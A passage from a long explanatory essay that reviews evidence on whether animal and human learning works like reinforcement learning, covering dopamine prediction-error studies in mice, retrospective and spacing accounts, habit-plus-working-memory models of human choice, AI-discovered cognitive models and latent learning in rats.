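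The researchers then stimulated the D1 cells of untrained mice in seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and ramps that rose or fell, and measured the resulting dopamine. A steady train mimics a value that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and then drops back to 0. With no reward and γ = 0.9, the formula gives an error of 0.9 when the train starts, −0.1 at each step while it continues, and −1 when it stops. Dopamine rose at the start, settled slightly below its resting level and dipped at the end. The rise is surprising because D1 cells inhibit the cells they connect to. D1 activity seems to have a fast positive effect on the dopamine cells followed by a slower negative one, which together come close to subtracting the earlier value from the later one.

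Because untrained mice showed these responses, Campbell and colleagues conclude that the subtraction is hardwired. The balance between the fast and slow effects also determines the discount factor, which they estimated at 0.53 per second. This is close to the 0.56 that an earlier team found in mice waiting for delayed rewards, though another team's estimate was about 0.9.

They also tested the circuit with real water. When a drug silenced this part of the striatum, dopamine cells responded much more to water that an odour had signalled, but their response to unexpected water did not increase. This is what should happen if the striatum supplies the expectation that dopamine cells subtract from the reward. It is the most detailed evidence so far that part of a mammal's brain carries out a named RL computation.

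### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different explanation of the same signal. In temporal-difference learning, an animal looks forward from a cue and learns how often a reward follows. On their account, the animal instead looks back from an important event, searching its memory for what usually comes before it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

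The two questions can have different answers. Suppose a tone sounds ten times in an hour and sugar water always follows. Reward follows every tone, and a tone precedes every reward. Now add ten drops of sugar water at random. Reward still follows every tone, but only half of the rewards have a tone before them. An animal that knows how common tones and rewards are can convert one figure into the other with Bayes' rule:

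P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Here there are twice as many rewards as tones, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which they expected the two accounts to make different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine is a prediction error, the response should be largest for the first drops, which the mice expect least, and then shrink a little as they come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar was good. Dopamine responses were also larger after a long wait than after a short one, but the prediction error should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.

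Other tests used a tone that came three seconds before the sugar water. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation. When the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not fall as discounting predicts. When the sugar water stopped altogether, the mice stopped licking at the tone, but their dopamine response to it continued. Adding unannounced drops of sugar water, as in the example above, weakened that response faster than withholding the sugar water did.

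That last result depends on what the learner counts as a situation, which also complicated claims about behaviour. A model that represents only the seconds between tone and reward does not change when extra drops arrive at other times. If the model also represents the wait between trials, the extra drops raise the value of waiting. The tone is then a smaller improvement and should produce a smaller error.

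Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, used this point against the retrospective account. They gave mice extra rewards either without warning or after a second cue. Both changes reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue, so on the retrospective account, responses to that cue should weaken in both cases. Licking and dopamine fell only when the extra rewards came without warning. A temporal-difference model with a suitable description of the time between trials could explain this result.

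*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends backward learning by pointing out that two cues that precede the same reward may become interchangeable to a mouse, in which case every reward still has "a cue" before it. Each side can therefore defend its account by changing what it assumes the mouse represents. The growing response to the first drops of sugar is harder to explain this way, because the mice had no earlier training that could have created an expectation.

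### Why more pairings did not teach more

In 2026 the same laboratory reported a result about the speed of learning. In the example of the rat and the pellet, the value of the sound after n trials was 1 − 0.7ⁿ. This value depends only on the number of trials, so a rat given ten times as many trials in an hour would learn far more in that hour.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this with thirsty mice. Each trial was a quarter-second tone followed by sugar water. One group had 60 seconds between trials and 50 trials a day, and another had 600 seconds between trials and six trials a day. The researchers recorded when each mouse began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water arrived.

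| Gap between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Gap × trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

For gaps of up to ten minutes, the mice took about an hour and a half of training to learn, regardless of the number of pairings. Removing nine of every ten pairings did not slow their learning. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with the 60-second gap and after 3.6 with the 600-second gap. The rule did not hold at one hour, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials. In a version with mild shocks instead of sugar, mice with gaps three times as long learned to freeze in a third as many trials.

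Teachers have long known that spaced practice works better than cramming, but an exact proportion is new, and Burke and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. Another group of mice had six trials a day with 60-second gaps and learned as slowly as the mice that had 50, so the excitement of getting only six rewards a day does not explain why the 600-second mice learned quickly. Keeping mice on this schedule in the apparatus for another 55 minutes made no difference, so time spent there without reward was not the reason either. Filling the long gaps with other tones did not slow the 600-second mice.

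The retrospective account predicts that the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If an animal updates its beliefs only when a reward arrives, and those beliefs should reflect roughly the last hour, then each reward should count for about a sixtieth if there were 60 in that hour, and about a sixth if there were six. The temporal-difference model the researchers fitted could not reproduce this pattern, even though it represented the time between trials. When they set its learning rate proportional to the gap by hand, it came closer, but it still needed more total time when trials were further apart.

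This is a serious problem for the textbook algorithm, but less of one for the broader idea that animals learn from reward, because learning still happens when reward arrives under the retrospective account. Turner's claim that reward strengthens what led up to it does not depend on whether the brain looks forwards from cues or backwards from rewards. The mice also received the sugar water whether or not they licked, so the results bear on how animals learn to predict reward from cues, and only indirectly on how they learn what to do.

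### Errors about actions

Some dopamine cells do not seem to carry information about reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a port on one side when they heard mostly low tones and to the other side when they heard mostly high ones, and rewarded correct choices. In the lower striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, the back end of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and barely responded to the reward.

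Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal in the tail of the striatum as an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. If a mouse goes left half the time after low tones, going left produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1. The recordings fitted this interpretation. The signal shrank over weeks of training, and changes in the speed or angle of movement did not account for the decline. It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which meant the mouse was making an old movement in a new situation. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on the signal.

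The action signal also drives learning. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice biased them towards making that choice again, while stimulating it at the outcome did not. A learner with only this signal would become more likely to repeat its past choices, whether or not they were rewarded. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore propose that the reward signal first biases the animal towards the right action, and the action signal then strengthens its tendency to repeat that action.

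Animals also learn about things that have no reward attached. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*). Release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, once reward was involved, errors in predicting reward.

*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, a 2024 study, compared three other parts of the striatum and found that models that learn the values of actions still captured the main patterns, though the regions differed. The 1997 hypothesis therefore seems to describe some dopamine signals well, particularly those in the lower striatum, but not dopamine in general.

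### Dopamine in a deep network

Most of these experiments lasted days and used simple tasks. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed 40 mice from their first day on a harder task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

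The mice learned different strategies. Some connected each side with its own response. Others learned about only one side, such as by turning the wheel one way when they saw the pattern on the left and the other way whenever they did not. Both strategies work, and each mouse's bias in the first days predicted which one it would use weeks later. Dopamine in the upper outer striatum reflected the strategy. In a mouse that had learned only about the left, patterns on the left produced a dopamine response and patterns on the right did not, although the mouse was equally accurate on both. If dopamine had signaled an ordinary prediction error based on all the available information, it would have responded to both.

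Simple RL models, which start with a fixed list of situations and learn a value for each, could not reproduce this. A deep neural network trained by RL could, because it had to learn how to represent the screen as well as how to respond to it. But Liebana and colleagues had to give the network several teaching signals, each adjusting only some of its connections. Here the brain resembles modern RL more than the textbook version, though most artificial systems train the whole network with one reward.

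### Whether synapses can hold a policy

Leventov's objection about neurons and synapses left open whether anything in the brain adjusts a policy as an RL rule does. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, are the place to look. Cells in the cortex that respond to sights and sounds send fibres to striatal cells, and active D1 cells release particular movements from inhibition. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reviews how dopamine changes these connections. When an unexpected reward releases dopamine, connections onto D1 cells that were active just beforehand become stronger. For example, if a mouse hears low tones, goes left and gets a drink, dopamine strengthens the recently active connections from "low tone" cells to "go left" cells. The next low tone will then bias the mouse slightly more towards going left.

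Similarly, the two-lever agent described earlier became more likely to pull the left lever after one reward. Neither the agent's adjustable numbers nor the mouse's synapses contain an instruction to go left.

Experiments on Greenstreet's mice provide evidence that the striatum works this way. Silencing the tail of the striatum made trained mice worse at the task. Silencing D1 cells on one side of the brain shifted their choices in one direction, and silencing the other main type of striatal cell shifted them in the opposite direction. By contrast, a drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening synapses impaired learning when mice received it during training but did not harm the performance of mice that had already learned. Similarly, an artificial network whose weights are frozen keeps doing what it has learned but learns nothing more.

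Brains differ from policy-gradient algorithms in how credit reaches the connections. A policy-gradient algorithm calculates a separate correction for every weight, while dopamine spreads over many synapses at once, and which of them change depends on which were recently active. Brains also have no clean division between a training phase and later use. These differences may affect what a brain can learn, but they do not support the claim that a brain has no policy. Leventov would need to show that some process other than reward learning shapes most of the human policy, which depends on how much people learn without reward.

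### When the signal is not a single number

Schultz and colleagues recognized from the start that if a single number tells an animal only that things went better than expected, the animal cannot tell which need it has met. It might then learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They expected other parts of the brain to track what each reward was.

The spacing experiments hint that mice learn about different kinds of reward separately. Burke and colleagues gave two drops of chocolate milk between trials to some of the mice whose trials were 600 seconds apart. If all rewards counted alike, the shorter gaps between rewards should have slowed learning about the sugar water to about 27 trials. The mice took 12, close to the 8.8 they would have needed without the milk. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, several groups now propose that different dopamine cells support several value estimates in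 parallel.

A learner with separate signals for food, water and company would still learn from reward, and designers can build artificial agents that way, but it would have no total reward. Suppose a hungry person gets 3 units of food reward and 1 of company one evening, and 1 of food and 3 of company on another. Which evening was more rewarding depends on how much a unit of company is worth in food, and the signals alone do not determine that. Some process has to weigh them when the person chooses, and the weights may change with hunger or mood. The question of whether people try to maximise "their reward" therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the weights.

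The presence of several signals is less of a problem for Turner's argument than for the view he opposes, because several signals could strengthen earlier thoughts as well as one could. The opposing view expects a trained mind to pursue its reward as such, which requires a particular quantity for it to pursue. Action prediction errors contain no score, so learning from them is not reinforcement learning as defined here, even though it uses dopamine and changes the same kind of synapse. To the extent that people have this signal, they keep doing some things simply because they have done them before.

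### From mice to people

Nobody can ethically repeat most of these experiments on healthy people, so the human evidence is less direct. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, a review, describes a study in which volunteers played for money while researchers measured their brain activity and dopamine release. People with more activity in the midbrain dopamine regions also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In another study, dopamine release in the striatum correlated with performance on a task that required learning from uncertain rewards. Both studies measured dopamine with PET scans, which add up release over many minutes, so they can link dopamine with learning from reward but cannot show a burst moving from a reward to a cue.

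Two studies that Dudhabhate and Costa cite come closer. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave volunteers drugs that raise or lower dopamine activity, and found that the drugs changed both the error signals in the striatum and how well people learned to choose the options that paid. In 2016 Kenneth Kishida and colleagues used electrodes to measure dopamine in the striatum at sub-second intervals in patients undergoing brain surgery for Parkinson's disease. While the patients played an investment game, their dopamine reflected the usual prediction error combined with how much better or worse they would have done with a different bet. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't include that comparison, since an agent learns only from the reward it received. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells, so these patients may not be typical.

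People and mice share the same basic anatomy, and the human results are what one would expect if people had a similar signal, so it is reasonable to believe that human brains contain something like a reward prediction error. But nobody knows whether people follow the spacing rule, or whether their discount factor comes from the same circuit. The mouse experiments also mostly used thirsty animals working for a drink that came within seconds. They do not show whether a dopamine signal could connect people's decisions with much later rewards, such as a monthly salary or a degree that takes years.

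People can also rely less on the reward signal because they can learn from instructions. Liebana's mice needed thousands of trials to learn to turn a wheel towards a striped pattern, but a person could do it after hearing one sentence. The person's dopamine cells may still respond to each success, but they would have had little to do with the learning.

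## How people learn from reward in choice experiments

A person's brain can contain a reward prediction error signal even if the person makes most choices by some other method. To study how people choose, psychologists have volunteers make the same kind of choice hundreds of times, usually by pressing keys for points, and then look for the learning rule that best predicts their choices. Model-free RL has long been the usual candidate, and it generally fits well. But memory and a tendency to repeat earlier choices can produce much the same behavior, and experiments designed to separate these from RL have found that RL explains surprisingly little once they are accounted for.

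### Fitting a learning rule to choices

A simple RL model of a volunteer has two adjustable numbers, the learning rate α and a number β that sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher value. Suppose Priya chooses between keys A and B, which both start with a value of 0. She presses A, earns 1 point and presses A again. If α is 0.5, the point raises the value of A to 0.5, and the softmax rule with β = 2 gives her second press a probability of 0.73. If α is 0.1, the value rises only to 0.1 and the probability is 0.55. Her repeat is therefore evidence for the higher learning rate. If she had switched to B, the lower rate would have fit better, because it gives that choice a probability of 0.45 rather than 0.27. A computer does this for all her choices and finds the α and β that make the whole sequence most probable.

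Researchers then compare the best version of this rule with the best versions of others, either penalising extra adjustable numbers or testing each rule on fresh data. They can only rank the rules they include. If Priya used a different method, fitting this rule still produces a learning rate, and researchers can't tell from the number alone that it is meaningless.

Memory causes one such mistake. If Priya just goes by what A paid last time, an RL model will fit her choices well with α = 1, because V + 1 × (r − V) equals r. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, warns that researchers can easily mistake working memory, the short-term store people use to keep a phone number in mind, for fast RL. But working memory holds only a few things and loses them quickly, while an RL rule that keeps a separate value for each option need not learn about each one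 more slowly when there are more of them.

A tendency to repeat choices can look like a bias in learning. Many studies have reported that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Suppose Tom tends to press the same key as before, whatever the outcome, so he often stays with a key after it fails. A model with no term for repetition can fit this only by giving him a low learning rate for bad outcomes, so he appears to learn little from them. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners who repeated their choices but learned equally from good and bad outcomes, and the usual model found a bias towards good outcomes. They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions. The bias appeared under the usual model but vanished when the model included a tendency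 to repeat that builds up gradually. With the same correction, the bias remained in only one of two older datasets.

*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) replied with a reanalysis of nine experiments with 363 people. Allowing for repetition reduced the bias, but it remained in most of the experiments and in all nine combined. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, then found a problem with this correction. Using the designs of ten published experiments, they simulated learners who repeated their choices but had no bias, and fitted a model that included both repetition and bias. The fitted model still showed a bias in nearly every case. One cause was the small number of choices per person. Another was a fitting method that pulled the estimate of repetition towards zero, so that some of the repetition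 was counted as bias. When they used a test that allows for this error, they no longer found support for some of the published biases, though a bias remained across the studies as a whole. So people probably learn somewhat more from outcomes that confirm their choices, but by less than the early studies suggested.

### Collins's picture task

Collins asked how much RL remains after accounting for working memory. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children from the age of eight, adults, and patients with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, volunteers saw one picture at a time, such as an elephant, and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, which never changed within a block, and the feedback was always truthful. Each picture came up 10 to 15 times, mixed in with the others. Each block had two to six pictures, so only some blocks fitted comfortably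 into working memory.

People were close to perfect almost at once with two pictures but improved gradually with six, as expected from an RL rule with a modest learning rate. Earlier work by Collins and others had explained this by combining a fast, forgetful memory that handles small blocks with a slow RL process that matters more as memory fills up.

The new test was based on which mistakes people made. Suppose the middle key is correct for the elephant, and Sam has wrongly pressed left twice and has never tried right. If he learns by RL and makes another mistake, he should be more likely to press right than left, because two failures have lowered the value of left. For every error, Collins counted how often the person had made that same error before and how often they had made the other one. A learner that uses negative feedback should have a lower count for the error it has just made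 than for the other error.

People showed this pattern in blocks with few pictures. The gap between the counts narrowed as the number of pictures grew, and it had effectively disappeared at six pictures in four of the five datasets that included blocks of that size. In two datasets the gap reversed late in the larger blocks, so that people's errors tended to be ones they had already made more often. Carelessness does not explain this, because enough random pressing to remove the gap would have made people much less accurate than they were.

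The older theory predicts some fading, because memory is good at avoiding past errors and contributes less in large blocks. But every version of memory plus RL that Collins tried predicted a clear gap at six pictures, even when the RL part learned nothing from errors. Such an RL part doesn't steer the learner away from old mistakes, but memory does, and it still has some influence with six pictures. The gap can close only if the slow process pulls people back towards their mistakes.

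### A habit that ignores the outcome

The model that fitted best in all six datasets replaces RL with a habit. The RL part of the older model moved the value Q of a key by α(r − Q) after each press, with r at 1 for a correct press and 0 for a wrong one. The habit strength H follows almost the same rule, except that r has gone:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

Every press strengthens the link between the picture and the key, whether or not the press was correct. Collins tested this by letting the value of an error range from 0 to 1. The model fit best when an error was worth 1, the same as a success, though the link could still strengthen less after an error.

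In the model, a person chooses from memory with probability w on each trial, and from habit otherwise. w is ρ × min(1, K/n), where n is the number of pictures, K is how many the person can hold in mind, and ρ is the person's general reliance on memory. Someone with K = 3 and ρ = 0.9 relies on memory for 90% of choices with two or three pictures, but only 45% with six.

Neither memory nor habit alone is enough to learn a large block. Memory fades as other pictures come and go, and habit only repeats what the person has already done. In a short example of how they succeed together, the elephant's correct key is the middle one, the habits for all three keys start at 1/3, and each press moves that key's habit three tenths of the way to 1.

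| Elephant trial | Source of the choice | Key | Feedback | Left habit after | Middle habit after | Right habit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess | Left | Wrong | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Memory | Middle | Correct | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Memory | Middle | Correct | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Memory | Middle | Correct | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Habit | Middle | Correct | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

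With the value of β in Collins's model, a learner with only the habit would press left again after trial 1 with a probability of about 99%, and each further mistake would strengthen the habit of pressing left. On trial 2, the learner instead remembers that left was wrong and happens to try the middle key. Because of memory, the learner then keeps pressing the middle key for long enough to build a habit. By trial 5, several other pictures have intervened and the learner has forgotten what happened with the elephant. A learner with only memory would have to guess and be right a third of the time. With the habit, the learner is right almost every time, although no reward ever acted on the habit directly.

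The same sequence shows why learners repeat errors. If the learner had chosen by habit on trial 2, they would have pressed left again and strengthened that habit to 0.67. With six pictures this happens often, so the tendency to repeat old errors out of habit roughly cancels out the tendency to avoid them from memory.

Collins also simulated a task with only two options, one of which was rewarded more often. Habit alone did no better than chance. When half the choices were based on a simple memory of each option's last result, the habit came to favour the better option much as an RL learner would. Most laboratory tasks have two options, and therefore only one wrong option, so researchers cannot run the error test on them. This may be why such a habit went unnoticed for so long in data that RL models fitted well.

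Other evidence makes a habit of this kind plausible. It closely resembles what mice would learn from the action prediction errors described earlier. In people, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separately varied how often volunteers made a response and how much the response was worth. Responses made more often became stronger habits, and the strength of these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

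### How firmly the result excludes RL

Truthful feedback might have discouraged people from using RL, because one correct press shows which key is right and leaves nothing to average. Collins therefore analyzed a seventh dataset, in which 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials. The correct key produced positive feedback 92% of the time in some blocks and 77% in others. A model combining memory with a habit that ignores outcomes again fitted best. But in this version the memory part used a prediction error and could average over several trials. It differed from ordinary RL mainly in forgetting quickly and in having less influence in larger blocks. Collins counts it as working memory because of those two differences, though a critic could fairly call it RL with a short memory.

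Collins also fitted a model that combined memory, habit and RL. It reproduced the pattern of errors, which it was bound to do because it included both memory and habit, but the RL part did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. This is evidence that RL contributed little in these blocks, which lasted minutes. The volunteers' brains may still have been learning values in the background, and Collins accepts that other designs might bring such learning out.

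*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper, used a model with a working memory part and an RL part, and links striatal dopamine to both. If Collins is right about the slow process, some of the learning attributed to RL in such models could be habit. If dopamine also supports working memory, the prediction errors seen in human brain scans may partly reflect fast, deliberate learning rather than the slow, automatic kind that textbooks describe.

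### Rules found by computer

Collins chose her candidate models by hand, so a better rule could have been missing from her list. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by using neural networks to find the update rule. In the experiment, 862 volunteers repeatedly chose among four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over time. The researchers fitted every model to 80% of the people and tested it on people outside that group, so a flexible model could not come out ahead by overfitting.

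| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Best hand-written RL model | 60.6% |
| RL structure, with any update rule the network could find | 60.8% |
| The same, with access to the values of all four keys | 65.4% |
| Separate, flexible memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

The second and third rows show where the textbook model fails. When a network was free to use any formula for updating a key's value from its old value and the latest reward, it settled on something close to the textbook formula and predicted people's choices no better. The mistake was therefore to assume that people carry forward only a single running value for each key. The model with a flexible memory did as well as the unrestricted network, and it calculated each key's new value from the latest reward without using the old value. Its memory of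 earlier rewards changed how strongly it responded to the new one.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) had AI write the rules as readable computer programs. Their system, DataDIVER, starts with programs that predict a subject's next choice. A language model repeatedly rewrites them, and the system keeps the versions that predict best. A further round shortens the programs while keeping their accuracy above a set minimum. The researchers applied DataDIVER to five datasets: one from people, one from monkeys, one from fruit flies and two from rats. They then tested the programs on subjects whose data had not been used in the search.

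On the human data, the best programs beat the standard hand-written model by an average of 5.8 percentage points in the probability they typically gave to a person's actual choice. On the animal data, the gains were about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points. An unrestricted neural network still beat the programs by 0.9 percentage points on the human data. The task again had four keys and rewards of up to 100 points, and the data are probably the same as Eckstein's, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

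The human programs seemed at first to contain an ordinary prediction-error rule. When the researchers removed parts of the code, they found they could replace this rule with a simpler one, in which the latest reward overwrites the value of the key the person pressed and the values of the other three keys drift towards the recent average reward. Suppose a key has just given a reward of 60. A learner that averages the key's last two rewards values it at 70 if the previous reward was 80 and at 50 if it was 40, so it is more likely to choose the key again when the earlier reward was higher. Under the overwriting rule, the key is worth 60 in both cases, but the earlier 80 raises the recent average and makes the other keys more attractive. People who follow this rule should therefore be more likely to stay with a key when its last reward was high, but more likely to switch when the rewards before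 that were high.

Kasenberg and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the most recent reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, while rewards from two to ten trials back made them less likely to. Eckstein and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, in which people stayed more often with a key whose payments had just risen than with one whose payments had just fallen. An RL model that keeps a running average of rewards predicts the opposite.

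Two of the programs also contained an odd rule that choosing another key once erases the tendency to return to the first. A prediction based on this rule also held. After a single switch, people were more likely to go back to a key the longer they had been pressing it, but only for runs of up to about five presses. After longer runs, the chance of going back fell.

Overwriting is the same as a learning rate of 1, so someone could still call it RL. But the prediction error is then unnecessary, because the new value is the same whatever the person expected. Overwriting also suits this task, in which payments drift and the latest one is often the best guide to the next. The programs for other species were quite different. Those for the flies, for instance, kept a prediction-error rule with a changing learning rate. Kasenberg and colleagues treat all the programs as hypotheses that need new experiments,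 since a program can predict choices without working as the brain does. Even so, the programs are a reason to be cautious about applying a learning rule from thirsty mice to people playing for points.

### Learning rates that depend on the task

If people learned by an RL rule with a fixed learning rate, a person who learned fast in one task should learn fast in another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 the same three tasks. In one, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In another, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box occasionally switched. The third was the picture task with three buttons and up to five pictures.

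The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.22 with the butterflies, 0.77 with the boxes and 0.07 with the pictures. It varied more between tasks than between people within a task. The high rate for the boxes makes sense because the boxes switched, so updating quickly helped. The low rate for the pictures also makes sense, because the model for that task had a separate memory part, which probably accounted for most of the fast learning and left little for the RL part.

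The learning rate for bad outcomes rose from childhood into early adulthood in the picture task, but in the box task it fell, reaching its lowest point at about 13 to 15. An error in the picture task always meant that the button was wrong, while the correct box was empty a quarter of the time, so a good learner should adjust more after an error in the picture task than after an empty box. The older participants may have been better at judging which task they were in.

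To check that the fitting method had not created the differences between tasks, Eckstein and colleagues simulated learners with the same learning rates in all three tasks, and the method correctly found no differences. Some features of the real people did carry over. For example, those who chose more randomly in the butterfly task tended to do so in each of the other two. But a fitted learning rate seems to describe a person in a particular task rather than a fixed setting of that person's brain. If people do use an RL rule, something else adjusts it to suit the situation.

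### Whether a learner needs values

Some psychologists doubt that the brain scores every option on a common scale. They have proposed keeping RL but dropping values, using policy-gradient models instead. Animal data offer some support. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a 2023 study of nine mice learning to collect a reward after a cue, found that a policy-gradient model fitted the animals' behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

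Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that this does not get rid of values. A policy-gradient learner can act without them, but it needs them in order to learn. The two-lever agent described earlier could learn from the immediate reward alone only because pulling a lever had no later consequences. When actions do have later consequences, the update becomes

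θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

where R is the discounted total of all the rewards that follow the action.

Suppose a student can spend an evening working in a bar for £40 or studying for nothing, and studying earns a £100 prize at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total R is 40 for the bar and 90 for studying. A learner that used only the immediate reward would strengthen working in the bar and never strengthen studying. R is a single sample of the action's value, which is the quantity the proposal was meant to remove. The learner can discard each sample after using it, so it doesn't need to store values long term, but it must remember what it did until the later rewards arrive. Fox and Loewenstein note that some variants instead keep a fading trace of past actions and never record the value, although one could still calculate it from what they store.

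In key-pressing experiments, a press usually affects only its own reward, so the experiments cannot distinguish reward from value. Collins's task has the same limitation. The habit she describes does work without value, but participants never had to give up points now for more points later. Fox and Loewenstein argue that the need for values comes from assuming that the learner tries to maximise a discounted total of reward. They say researchers should test that assumption before arguing about which algorithm does the maximising.

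This doesn't undermine Turner's claim that a policy need not aim at reward, but it does mean that his pizza example is an easy case, because the reward comes within moments of the thoughts it strengthens.

### Whether the mixture is still RL

Someone who thinks people are RL agents can accept all of Collins's results and reply that she has only discovered how people do RL. Her volunteers used numerical scores to learn which keys to press, which is RL in the broad sense. Collins finds that the two parts together learn a good policy, and her claim that neither is an RL process is about each part separately. The mixture would also pass the first half of the test for mixed systems, because if different keys scored, the person would, through memory, end up pressing different keys.

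The reply is correct, but the broad sense supports fewer conclusions about people. In the algorithms Turner has in mind, reward strengthens actions and an action that earns 0 leaves the policy unchanged, whereas in Collins's habit an action that earns 0 still becomes stronger. Reward shapes the habit only because the person remembers what worked and chooses to do it again. Someone who learned this way would form habits from whatever they had reason to do often, and a few from mistakes they repeated often enough.

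Those reasons came from outside the experiment. The volunteers had agreed to take part and already wanted to get the answers right, and the instructions explained how the task worked. In one of Collins's datasets, 30 students tried to win points in half of the blocks and to avoid losing them in the other half, and they behaved the same way in both. This suggests that the feedback served mainly as information about which key was correct. A drink also gives a thirsty mouse information, but it meets a need that the mouse had before the experiment began.

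These tasks reveal a lot about how people learn what works over a few minutes, but much less about how they come to want things. Wanting to be a nurse, or to stay friends with someone, develops over years and involves hunger, pain, praise and company, which these tasks don't provide. An RL rule too weak to detect in a block of six pictures might still matter over years, and a habit that strengthens with each repetition might matter even more.

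## Learning without reward: planning, imitation and instruction

The volunteers in those choice experiments saw a result after every press, but people learn most of what they know about the world without such feedback. Someone who has walked to a new office for a month can tell a visitor where the pharmacy is, even if they have never needed it. A purely model-free learner couldn't, because it stores only the values or habits that past reward has built up. Such knowledge is a counterexample to RL in general if reward has to drive all learning, but an RL agent can learn a great deal in other ways if reward only has to supply its goals.

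### Rats in a maze without food

*Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes a 1930 experiment in which Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onward. If rats learn a maze only through reward, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved as slowly as the always-rewarded group had in its first days. Instead, the third group's errors fell sharply on day 12, as a textbook figure in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows, and these rats then made slightly fewer wrong turns than the always-rewarded group. Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that reward affects whether animals use what they know, not whether they learn it.

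Even the rats that never found food in the maze improved a little, and *Tell me why* (2024), a paper on memory, suggests that getting out was a small reward. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised those that present the experiments as clear proof that learning needs no reinforcement. But a small reward for getting out can't explain the late-fed rats' sudden improvement, because they had received it for ten days and still made many errors. A simple temporal-difference learner would have needed many more trials to pass the value of the food back through the maze, one junction at a time.

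Jensen also objects to treating Tolman's explanation, that rats form a "cognitive map" of the maze, as the only one. In a 1946 experiment, Tolman and two colleagues blocked the rats' usual path to food and offered 18 others. The path that the most rats chose would have been a shortcut to the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that this result replicates poorly. Rats may therefore learn a lot from wandering through a maze without forming a map they can use to find shortcuts.

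One RL method can learn in this way without a full map. It uses a "successor representation", which records how often the agent can expect to visit each place after taking a given action, counting later visits for less. Write M(s, s′, a) for the expected visits to place s′ after taking action a in place s, and R(s′) for the reward there. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′)

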